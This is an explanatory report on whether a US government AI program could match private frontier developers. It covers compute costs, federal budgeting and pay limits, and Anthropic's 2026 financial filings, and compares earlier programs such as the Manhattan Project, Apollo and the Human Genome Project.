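# Could a US government program outspend or out-staff private frontier AI developers?

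## What leading AI development requires, and how the federal government spends, hires and buys

Private companies train the most capable AI models in the United States. Companies that work at or near the highest capability yet reached are called frontier developers, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The federal government pays for AI research, buys AI systems and owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers, but it has trained no publicly known model at that level. Some people propose that it should, usually with the wartime atomic bomb project in mind. Whether it could do so depends on what the companies have that a government program would need, and on how the federal government gets money, pays staff and signs contracts.

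### What a frontier developer needs

A modern AI model consists mostly of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run sets those numbers. A cluster of computers feeds the model text and code in small pieces (tokens), compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The process covers trillions of tokens and takes weeks or months. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training software reinforces whatever led to good answers.

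Compute means the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models, or the total calculation done, which engineers count in FLOP (arithmetic operations). A common rule of thumb for the basic stage of training is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By the rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years to do this, and ten thousand such chips working in step would need about two and a half weeks. Frontier runs are much larger, which is why developers want very large numbers of chips on one fast network. The same number of chips spread across a dozen unconnected buildings would be much less useful for training.

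Such a cluster takes time to build, even with ample money. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and buyers reserve output long in advance. The chips need data centers with heavy cooling, and the largest new sites draw around a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. A grid connection on that scale can take years. Frontier developers rent much of this infrastructure from hyperscalers, the companies that build and rent out very large data centers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Alphabet also develops frontier AI itself through Google DeepMind, which it owns.

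Leading AI development also requires experienced people and data. Relatively few researchers have taken a very large training run from plan to finished model, and much of what they know, such as how to keep a run stable and which small experiments predict results at full size, isn't in textbooks. The data includes public text, licensed archives, examples written by paid experts, and tasks that a computer can score. The government could contribute its scientific and classified records, which no company can get by searching the web.

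All of these are running costs as much as purchases. A developer uses compute for experiments before the main training run and for serving customers after it, when it is already preparing the next model. A government that bought one excellent cluster and then stopped spending would soon fall behind.

### Three routes, and what "outspend" would mean in each

The federal government could build a rival program with its own data centers and researchers. It could consolidate the compute and staff of several private developers into one federally directed project. Or it could leave the firms private and steer them as a customer, a regulator, a tester of their models or simply a powerful party making requests.

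A rival program would have to beat only the best single developer, not the whole industry combined. It could also avoid some of what hyperscalers spend, because part of that money goes to serving paying customers and the program could operate without any. But it would then have no revenue, so Congress would have to keep renewing its funding. Because chips and power are scarce and the companies are also trying to buy them, federal spending would partly bid up their prices. To out-staff the companies, the program would have to recruit enough people from a small experienced group, most of whom already have well-paid jobs.

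Under consolidation, the chips and buildings already exist, so outspending means paying for them. The Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and someone must then cover the operating costs. Out-staffing private developers would be harder, because it would depend on keeping researchers who did not choose a federal employer and can resign.

The government barely needs to outspend private developers to steer them. A contract worth a small fraction of a firm's revenue can still influence the firm if it wants the next one, and a rule costs the Treasury very little. But the government does need enough officials who understand the models to know what to ask for and to check whether they got it. Steering takes far fewer people than a rival program would, but they come from the same small pool.

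### A very large budget, little of it free

Total federal spending far exceeds any company's. In February, the Congressional Budget Office (2026), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, projected that the government would spend $7.4 trillion, or 23.3 percent of gross domestic product, in fiscal 2026, which ran from October 1, 2025, to September 30, 2026. Treasury figures in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) put the actual total at $7.40 trillion.

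One percent of that is $74 billion. Congress appropriated $49.1 billion for the entire Department of Energy, including nuclear weapons, in fiscal 2026, according to the department's *Budget in Brief* (2026). A small share of federal spending could therefore transform a single agency's budget, but the total is a poor guide to what an AI program could obtain. That depends on how much of the money the government can assign to AI, how soon, and with whom it can spend it.

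In recent years, roughly a quarter of federal spending has gone through annual appropriations, where a new AI program would normally compete for money. About half of that quarter pays for defense. The rest of the budget includes spending under laws that stay in force until Congress changes them, such as those behind Social Security and most of Medicare, as the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* explains. It also includes interest on the debt, which the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026) puts at about $1.1 trillion in fiscal 2026, more than defense.

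None of this is a hard limit. The government already runs a deficit, and another $74 billion would have raised the fiscal 2026 deficit by less than 4 percent. It has also borrowed more than this before. BNN Bloomberg puts the deficit at $2.77 trillion for fiscal 2021, when Congress was paying for pandemic relief. Congress can find very large sums quickly once enough members agree that there is an emergency, but whether they would agree about AI is a political question. The budget trend doesn't help, because the Congressional Budget Office expects the programs that Congress funds year by year to shrink relative to the economy through 2036, while interest, Social Security and Medicare grow.

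### From a request to a payment

News reports often confuse budget requests, appropriations, obligations and outlays. A president's budget request is a set of recommendations that Congress can ignore. An appropriation is a law that lets a federal agency commit a stated sum to a stated purpose. The agency obligates the money when it signs a contract or otherwise binds the government to pay, and the payment itself is an outlay. According to *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2022), the agency must keep to the amount, purpose and period set in the appropriation, and except in limited circumstances it cannot refuse to spend the money.

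These stages can be years apart. Congress might appropriate the full cost of a data center in one year, the agency might sign the contract in the next, and the Treasury would then pay in installments as the building went up. A company's capital expenditure (capex), meaning money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment, corresponds most closely to outlays. A budget request is a poor comparison because Congress may not grant it. For example, the administration asked to move unspent infrastructure money into AI supercomputers for fiscal 2027, but the House Appropriations Committee left the transfer out of its bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026).

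The ordinary budget cycle is slow. Work on a president's budget begins about 18 months before the fiscal year it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025). Agencies usually send their requests to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in September, 13 months before the fiscal year starts. OMB cuts or changes them, agencies appeal, and the president is supposed to submit the result to Congress by the first Monday in February. Presidents face no penalty for missing that deadline, and the fiscal 2027 request arrived on April 3. Twelve subcommittees in each chamber then hold hearings and write spending bills, which both chambers must pass in the same form. After the bills become law, OMB normally releases the money to agencies in portions, often by quarter.

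Suppose officials thought of a new AI program in December 2026. Fiscal 2028 begins in October 2027, but the usual deadline for agencies to submit their budget requests for that year was September 2026. Unless the White House added the program itself over the winter, the program would have to wait for the fiscal 2029 budget. If Congress finished that budget on time, money would become available in October 2028, 22 months after officials thought of the program.

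When Congress does not finish appropriations on time, as often happens, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, usually at last year's funding level and without new programs. This is an annoyance for an established laboratory, but a new program may get no money until a full appropriation passes.

Congress can provide money faster in several ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* lists supplemental appropriations, which add money during a fiscal year, alongside regular and continuing appropriations. Saturno and Lynch give natural disasters and urgent military operations as the typical occasions. Congress can also put money into a reconciliation law, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority. The July 2025 reconciliation law included funds for the Energy Department's science office and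 its nuclear weapons agency. Agencies may also shift existing money between accounts or purposes, within limits that Congress sets. The 22-month wait is therefore a default that could shrink to weeks if Congress supports the president's request, or last indefinitely if it does not.

### Federal pay and the national laboratories

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades of ten steps each and an addition for local labor costs. By law, this pay cannot exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, the separate scale for senior officials. The Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* sets that level at $197,200. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*, for the Dallas area, starts grade 15, the highest, at $160,836 and adds about $5,400 a step until pay reaches the ceiling, so the top three steps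 all pay $197,200. Without the ceiling, the top step would pay about $209,000.

The scale also rises slowly. The Office of Personnel Management's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* lists a general raise of 1.0 percent for 2026 and no change in locality pay. Congress has exempted some agencies and types of specialists from the ordinary limits, and a serious AI program would seek an exemption too. Even the official rate for cabinet secretaries, at level I of the Executive Schedule, is only $253,100.

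The national laboratories offer a partial way around this. They are 17 Department of Energy research sites, nearly all run by contractors whose staff are not civil servants, so the General Schedule does not set their pay. The contractor may be a university, a company, a nonprofit or a partnership. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for example, is run by a joint venture of the University of Tennessee and the research organization Battelle. The government owns the facilities and reimburses the contractor's allowable costs, including salaries. A laboratory director has more freedom than an agency head to make competitive offers quickly, but far less than a company, because the department reviews what its contractors pay and the money still comes mostly from appropriations. The laboratory also cannot offer shares in a fast-growing company.

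### How agencies buy

The government can also pay private firms for compute, models or research. The main rulebook for federal purchasing is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Under it, an agency making a large purchase typically publishes what it wants, invites competing offers, judges them by criteria it has announced, and defends its choice if a losing bidder protests. Many contracts add detailed rules on accounting, audits and rights in the resulting technology. The procedure protects taxpayers against favoritism and inflated prices, but it can take many months and deter some firms that have never worked for the government. Simpler procedures exist for commercial products, so a subscription to an existing AI model is much easier to buy than a custom training cluster.

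Agencies use other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, to buy research and prototypes faster. Only agencies with specific authority from Congress may sign them, and the Defense Department uses them most. The agency and the supplier negotiate most terms directly, including who owns the results. If the Defense Department chose a prototype's supplier competitively and the prototype succeeds, the department can award that supplier a production contract without a second competition.

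That makes other transaction agreements well suited to an AI company that would balk at a traditional defense contract. An agency signing one still needs an appropriation that covers the purpose. The company can also decline in peacetime purchasing, so an agency with the funds, the authority and a well-drafted agreement may find that the developer it wants would rather sell its scarce compute to someone else.

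## What private developers spend: Anthropic's October 2026 filing and the cloud companies' 2026 budgets

Frontier developers mostly keep their accounts private, but Anthropic had to publish its own to sell shares to the public. On October 26 it filed a prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a week later it added third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1* (2026). These accounts give a fairly good idea of what one leading developer costs to run, and so of what a federal rival would have to spend.

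### What Anthropic spends

Anthropic earned more revenue between July and September than in the first half of the year, and its computing costs grew even faster.

| | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | $8.9 billion | about $9.8 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.69 billion | $0.57 billion |
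| Net loss | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion |

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the revenue and operating figures, and *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the first-half compute expense. The third-quarter compute figure is calculated from *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026), which puts it at 58 percent of revenue. The large net losses are mostly an accounting effect. Anthropic had sold notes that convert into shares, and as the company's value rose, it had to record the notes' higher value as a loss, though no cash left the company.

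At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a note for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You compares that with the $433 million Anthropic spent in all of 2023. According to the same note, OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year.

A federal program without customers could avoid part of this expense. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated less than a third of its first-half compute expense went to serving users of Claude, its AI model, and most went to research and development. If the split was similar in the third quarter, Anthropic was spending roughly $27 billion a year or more on the compute that a rival program would have to match. Matching one developer's research compute at that rate would therefore take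 more than half of the Energy Department's $49.1 billion appropriation.

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion. Nearly $8 billion of that was for staff and other costs besides compute, although $2 billion of this portion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

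Anthropic needed more compute in the third quarter than its long-term contracts supplied, so it bought $5.0 billion worth under short-term commitments, about half of the quarter's total. It told investors that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year deals and was the main reason for the operating loss. A federal program that suddenly received money and wanted to start training within months would be buying in the same expensive market, but it would need more compute and have no long-term contracts to supply part of it.

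### Money raised and money on hand

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as showing about $141 billion raised, $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in compute commitments. The amount raised fits the known funding rounds, including one in May that brought in $65 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, so the $131 billion probably includes something more. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion available by September 30, including a credit line. Anthropic left the total for commitments blank in the October filing, so the $800 billion is Mowshowitz's estimate. Anthropic gave the total as about $895.4 billion in an amendment a week later.

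If Mowshowitz's figures are about right, Anthropic has used only about $10 billion of its investors' money. Customers, whom a federal program would lack, have paid for most of its other spending. According to Tully, Anthropic's operations generated a net $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, and it spent just $482 million of that on capital expenditure. Anthropic holds most of the investors' money in reserve, which reassures the companies building data centers for it.

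The reserve grew again in November. Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion before subtracting fees and any shares that existing owners sold. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) had earlier put the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion, before the banks running the sale used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Anthropic therefore probably has well over $200 billion to draw on, more than four times the Department of Energy's annual appropriation. It raised the latest part of that within four weeks of publishing its prospectus.

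### Why $895 billion in commitments is not $895 billion spent

A commitment is a promise to pay later. It is closer to a federal obligation than to an outlay, though some of Anthropic's commitments are less binding than an obligation. Nearly all of the $895.4 billion is for compute and infrastructure, and Rijo says the payments will stretch over the next two decades. Spread evenly over twenty years, they would average about $45 billion a year, not far above what Anthropic already spends.

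*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) sets out a schedule of uneven payments. Contracts in the filing's main table call for $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028. With leases that have not started yet and deals that Anthropic signed after September, the expected payments for the year to September 2027 come to about $45.8 billion.

Anthropic has two further agreements with SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. At full delivery they cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Another $213.8 billion is for arrangements that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or permits, or that include a right to terminate. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of this by September 2027.

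So Anthropic's compute payments over that year will probably fall between $46 billion and $87 billion, depending mainly on how much SpaceX delivers and for how long. More short-term purchases could push them higher. One percent of federal spending, $74 billion, is within that range. The federal government could afford to match one developer, but Congress would have to provide about as much as the Energy Department's whole appropriation, or considerably more, and do so again the next year.

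The private commitments that a government program would have to outspend are also growing quickly. In early September, *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) relayed a count of $517 billion in compute deals for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's total reached $895.4 billion by November, but the two counts use different methods, so the rise somewhat overstates the change. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud, which can be compared directly, rose by $6.8 billion in a week, from $114.5 billion in the October 26 filing to $121.3 billion in the amendment. A new federal program that missed the current budget cycle would wait 22 months for its first funding through the ordinary budget process.

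### Who owns the machines

Anthropic's capital expenditure was tiny because it rents computing power. *AI: Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company's draft prospectus listed commitments of about $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon's cloud business and $31 billion to Microsoft. The prospectus also listed more than $160 billion for TPUs, AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom, and up to $86 billion for the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda.

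The cloud company usually buys and installs the chips, then charges for their use. Chips and other equipment make up around 80 percent of a data center's cost, so the cloud company pays for most of it upfront. For some sites, Anthropic has begun to buy or lease the chips itself and have another company run the building. It calls this Anthropic Direct and expects it to be cheaper than short-term rental. Tully points out that this approach requires far more capital than Anthropic has spent so far.

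Other companies help finance these deals. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt. Broadcom, a chip designer, guarantees $29 billion of it and would bear much of the loss if Anthropic stopped paying.

This makes it easy to count the same machines twice. Suppose a hyperscaler spends $50 billion on a data center, and a developer signs a contract to rent it for $60 billion over several years. The first sum appears in the hyperscaler's capex and the second in the developer's commitments. Adding them gives $110 billion, but there is only one data center, and the rent pays for its construction, along with electricity, maintenance and the owner's profit. Oracle had signed contracts for $638 billion of revenue that it had not yet earned, according to *Who Pays for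 the AI Buildout?* (Zinner, 2026). Much of that backlog consists of AI developers' commitments, so adding it to those commitments would also count the same money twice.

The cost of the whole build-out is what the owners spend on buildings and equipment, not counting rent. The rent a developer pays is a better guide to what it takes to compete with that developer, because it covers only the capacity the developer uses.

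### The cloud companies' 2026 budgets

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). These plans total about $740 billion. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026).

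The 2026 figures are plans, but most of the year has passed and the companies have already spent a good part of the money. The figures equal about a tenth of federal spending in fiscal 2026 and about fifteen times the Energy Department's appropriation. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count that is the best indication of spending in later years. The count covers future spending by these four companies and Oracle, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so dividing it by a few years would give a misleading annual budget.

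A federal program would not have to match $740 billion, because much of that money does not pay for frontier AI. Amazon's capex includes warehouses, Meta uses many AI chips to choose advertisements and posts, and all four companies run ordinary software for themselves or their customers. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute goes to something other than frontier AI, even when the five frontier developers with the most compute are counted together. The hyperscalers publish no split between training and serving customers comparable to Anthropic's. A fixed split would mean little anyway, because an owner can use chips to train a model one month and rent them out to answer customers' questions the next.

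A federal program would still have to compete for chips, transformers, turbines and electricians with the companies spending the $740 billion. Those companies have already placed their orders, so the government would have to outbid some of them or use legal powers to go ahead of them.

### How large the private clusters are

Engineers often compare collections of different chips by converting their computing power into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that was the industry's standard for training in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's disclosed data-center power capacity corresponds to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and judges that Anthropic had significantly less at the end of 2025. If 1.7 million H100s could all work on one job, they would finish the previous section's example training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about two and a half hours. In practice, the chips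 are spread across many sites and jobs.

Single sites are smaller, but still very large. In July 2025, Elon Musk said that xAI was training models on 230,000 AI chips at Colossus 1, its Memphis site. At around 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, they draw roughly 320 megawatts. Musk also announced a first batch of 550,000 newer, faster chips for its successor, Colossus 2. Anthropic now rents capacity at both, so even a leading developer with ample money has found it quicker to rent running machines from a competitor than to wait for its own.

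Anthropic has much more capacity on order. In a May 2026 statement republished by the Singaporean investor GIC, it listed agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity with Amazon and another five with Google and Broadcom. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, the ten gigawatts would cost their owners up to $500 billion to build. A federal program with one percent of federal spending would need nearly seven years to pay for the same capacity, before buying any electricity. A one-gigawatt federal site looks much more feasible, at up to $50 billion spread over a few years of construction. It would be a serious training cluster, but with only a tenth of the capacity Anthropic has arranged from these suppliers.

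### What could shrink private spending

Private funding could also run out. The Next Web reports that Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning their capital spending exceeds the cash their operations bring in. Both can cover the gap for some time from savings, borrowing or share sales. In June, Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

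Oracle has less room to spend. According to Zinner, its operations produced $32 billion in cash in the fiscal year that ended in May, while it spent nearly $56 billion on capital projects and borrowed $46 billion. Hoffman (2026) reports in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* that by October the lenders financing the boom were showing noticeably more fear and exasperation.

The developers are vulnerable because their costs are more certain than their income. Of $630 billion in Anthropic contracts that Tully examined, $441 billion (70 percent) is non-cancellable, so the company must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers have made no comparable commitments and can leave when they like. Revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, after 144 percent in the second,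 and price cuts and discounts reduced it by about $600 million. Growth of 47 percent in three months is still extraordinary, but Anthropic signed its contracts expecting much larger revenue, and with these obligations it could get into trouble even if it grew at a normal pace.

Cloud companies and AI developers also depend on each other financially. Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon many times that sum for compute. If developers' revenue fell short of expectations, cloud companies could lose both rental income and the value of their investments, and would presumably cut their construction plans.

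Anthropic says the third-quarter loss was largely temporary, because cheaper long-term capacity will replace the short-term purchases as it becomes available. Its adjusted operating profit, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation charges, was 15 percent of revenue, down from 19 percent in the second quarter. Demand has also grown. More than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the past year, compared with 950 a year earlier. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent developers, rose from about $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

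Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, used Anthropic as a case study in August and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. Hoffman reported two months later that lenders were nervous, but Anthropic completed its record share sale in November, which is evidence against a general shortage of money. Financing will most likely constrain heavily indebted builders first. The strongest developers and the richest hyperscalers have enough cash to keep spending for at least another year or two.

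A slump would improve the government's position, but less than one might expect. Chips and power would become cheaper, experienced staff would be easier to hire, and companies that now turn down federal work might be eager for it. But owners would keep running their existing data centers as long as customers paid more than the cost of electricity and upkeep. Private compute spending would also be falling from a high level. If Anthropic's dropped by half from its third-quarter level, it would still be about $20 billion a year.

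## Four earlier federal programs: the atomic bomb, Apollo, the human genome and Covid vaccines

The federal government has at least twice spent a larger share of the economy on one technical goal than Anthropic spends now. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about 0.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) at its peak, and NASA received about 0.8 percent at the peak of Apollo, the Moon landing program (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). Today, those shares would be roughly $127 billion and $254 billion a year, while Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute.

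Two later programs cost much less but resemble the present situation more closely. The Human Genome Project raced a private company, and Operation Warp Speed paid private companies to develop and make Covid vaccines.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Human Genome Project | Operation Warp Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak cost | $939 million spent in 1944 | $3.0 billion in fiscal 1966 | about $437 million in fiscal 2003 (US share) | about $18 billion committed in 2020 |
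| Share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% (all of NASA: 0.8%) | about 0.004% | under 0.1% |
| Workforce | 125,000 at the peak | over 400,000 at the peak, including the rest of NASA | more than 1,000 researchers in six countries | mostly the vaccine makers' own staff |
| Decision to result | 3 years | 8 years | almost 10 years to a draft | 7 months |
| Private rival | none | none | Celera, from 1998 | none; the firms were suppliers |

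The figures for Apollo alone come from *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a comparison written for the Congressional Research Service.

### The Manhattan Project

President Franklin Roosevelt approved a plan for bomb-material plants in June 1942, and the Army tested the first bomb in July 1945. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives a peak of 125,310 employees in June 1944. Monthly spending rose from $2 million in January 1943 to $111 million in August 1944, according to figures from the official history that a reader posted under Wellerstein's article. Planners had expected to spend about $148 million from 1942 to 1944, but the project spent about $1.3 billion, nearly nine times as much.

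Few members of Congress knew enough to object. Under Secretary of War Patterson explained in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that the money came from the Army Corps of Engineers' appropriations and from a fund called "Expediting Production." In 1944 congressional leaders hid $800 million for the bomb under that heading in a military spending bill, and only seven or eight legislators knew about it, according to the reporter Catie Edmondson in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Vannevar Bush, who organized much of the government's wartime science, had feared that any appropriations committee would dismiss the bomb as science fiction, according to *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011).

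In February 1945, Patterson told the secretary of war that members of Congress were growing impatient with the project's size and cost, and that Representative Albert Engel would demand an investigation unless he learned more. The department eventually let Engel and some colleagues visit the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the project's district office, said in Manhattan Project Voices' *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview, Part 3* that he doubted the country could ever hide so large a project in peacetime, and thought it shouldn't be allowed to. A federal AI program on the scale of a frontier developer would therefore almost certainly have to win an open vote.

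The project also had first claim on materials. Wartime factories had to fill orders according to their priority rating. According to the official history by the Manhattan District (1947), the Army unit in charge, the project kept an ordinary overall rating to avoid attention, but from September 26, 1942, it could put the top rating, AAA, on individual orders when it could not otherwise get the goods in time. It had first claim on workers as well. Nichols recalled sending recruiters across the country for skilled tradesmen, with those east of the Mississippi going to Oak Ridge and those west of it to Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State. Berg and Ho compare the AAA rating to powers under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders first and direct some industrial output. Those powers could move a federal AI program ahead of the hyperscalers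 in the queue for chips and transformers, but they would not give it researchers.

Companies and universities did most of the work. DuPont built and ran Hanford, Union Carbide operated Oak Ridge's largest plant, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. DuPont was reluctant, and its president was persuaded only by a call from Roosevelt, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Corporate Partners* (2014). Critics had called the company a war profiteer after the First World War, so it insisted on a fee of one dollar and gave the government all the patents. It started work on Hanford under an informal letter, about nine months before a September 1943 document described the work in full, according to an introduction to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*.

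The government reimbursed DuPont for its employees' salaries at the rates the company already paid. Today's national laboratories inherited this arrangement. Congress intended the Atomic Energy Commission, the Manhattan Project's civilian successor, to keep contracting with companies and universities to run its sites, as *Economy in Government Contracting* records.

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to factories. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) attributes about 80 percent of spending through 1945 to plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and 4 percent to the Los Alamos laboratory. A single Oak Ridge plant, K-25, cost $512 million, about seven times as much as Los Alamos, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. In frontier AI, too, chips and data centers cost far more than researchers.

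Most of the workers built or operated plants, and the project could train operators quickly. Nichols recalled that Tennessee Eastman taught mostly young women, who on average had not finished eighth grade, to run the separation units at Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant. They produced more than the physicists who had designed the process, because they turned the knobs as instructed and did not stop to investigate every odd reading. Turnover was high, with about a fifth of Hanford's construction workers leaving each month, and the project's contractors made roughly 610,000 hires by the end of 1946.

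The scientists were harder to replace. Los Alamos and its related sites employed a couple of thousand people at most, by Wellerstein's reading of the employment records. The project generally paid scientists what they had earned before, which made it harder to attract specialists to a remote site. But the Army could assign soldiers, and by August 1945 about 1,800 enlisted men with technical skills were working at Los Alamos. A physicist's main alternatives were a university or another government-funded war project, such as radar. No company was selling atomic bombs, and the rival programs belonged to governments, chiefly Germany's.

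### Apollo

Apollo shows that Congress can support a very expensive technical program openly and without a war. In May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to fund a Moon landing, warning that it would "carry very heavy costs," and Congress agreed. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier 2026) finds that Apollo's funding increased tenfold in its first few years and reached about $42 billion a year in 2025 dollars. By 1966 NASA received about 4.4 percent of the federal budget, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*. Matching one leading AI developer's compute payments would take about one percent of today's federal budget.

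NASA also hired quickly, growing from about 10,000 civil servants in 1960 to nearly 35,000 by 1964. *The True Cost of Reaching the Moon* puts the peak workforce of NASA and its contractors at over 400,000, so more than nine in ten worked for companies or universities. NASA set the goal, wrote the specifications and checked the work, while firms such as Boeing, North American Aviation and Grumman built the rockets and spacecraft.

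These companies sold aircraft and missiles to other customers, so NASA faced some competition for engineers. But it was the only American customer for a Moon landing. An engineer who wanted to work on a Moon landing had to work for NASA or one of its contractors, and no company could offer shares in a profitable Moon business.

The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts total spending from 1960 to 1973 at $25.8 billion, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars, using the amounts NASA had contracted to spend. Annual spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and then declined. The decline suited a program that spent heavily on facilities and design early on. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* puts the expansion of NASA's sites at more than $2.2 billion over the decade, 90 percent of it before 1966.

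Apollo also had an end point, which a frontier AI program would lack. Once astronauts had landed on the moon, no competitor could make the achievement obsolete, and NASA stated in its fiscal 1974 budget that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no more money.

### The Human Genome Project and Celera

Of the four programs, only the Human Genome Project raced a company. It formally began in October 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy paid the American share from ordinary annual appropriations. Universities, nonprofit institutes and national laboratories employed most of the scientists. In Britain, the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, supported the Sanger Centre, a large sequencing center. By spring 1998, halfway through the schedule, the project had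 finished only a few percent of the sequence.

That May, J. Craig Venter, a geneticist who had left NIH six years earlier, announced a company that would sequence the genome by 2001 for $200 million to $300 million. Perkin-Elmer, whose instruments division made the leading sequencing machines, provided the money. The company, soon named Celera, installed about 300 of the latest model.

Sequencing machines could read only a few hundred letters at a time, so scientists had to break DNA into short pieces and use overlaps to put the pieces back in order. The public project first divided the genome into large sections and worked out where each belonged, then broke up and read the sections one by one. Celera broke up the whole genome at once and relied on computers to assemble tens of millions of fragments. This avoided the slow mapping stage but made errors more likely where the same sequence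 occurs in many places.

The public side reacted quickly. Within days, the Wellcome Trust roughly doubled its support, to £205 million over several years, so that the Sanger Centre could sequence a third of the genome. In the fall of 1998, the American agencies moved the deadline for a finished sequence from 2005 to 2003 and added a goal of a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 they moved the draft up to spring 2000. NIH gave $81.6 million to just three centers, at Washington University, Baylor College of Medicine and the Whitehead Institute, which together with the Sanger Centre and an Energy Department institute would do most of the sequencing. Several of the centers bought the same new machines as Celera, from its sister business.

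All this required little new federal money. The American project's budget rose by less than a fifth, from about $304 million in fiscal 1998 to $361 million in fiscal 2000. The project sped up mostly by concentrating work in the most productive centers, buying better machines and accepting a draft with gaps. NIH later estimated that the draft had cost about $300 million worldwide, close to Celera's planned budget. The government could therefore match Celera from a budget it already had, without waiting for Congress to create a new program.

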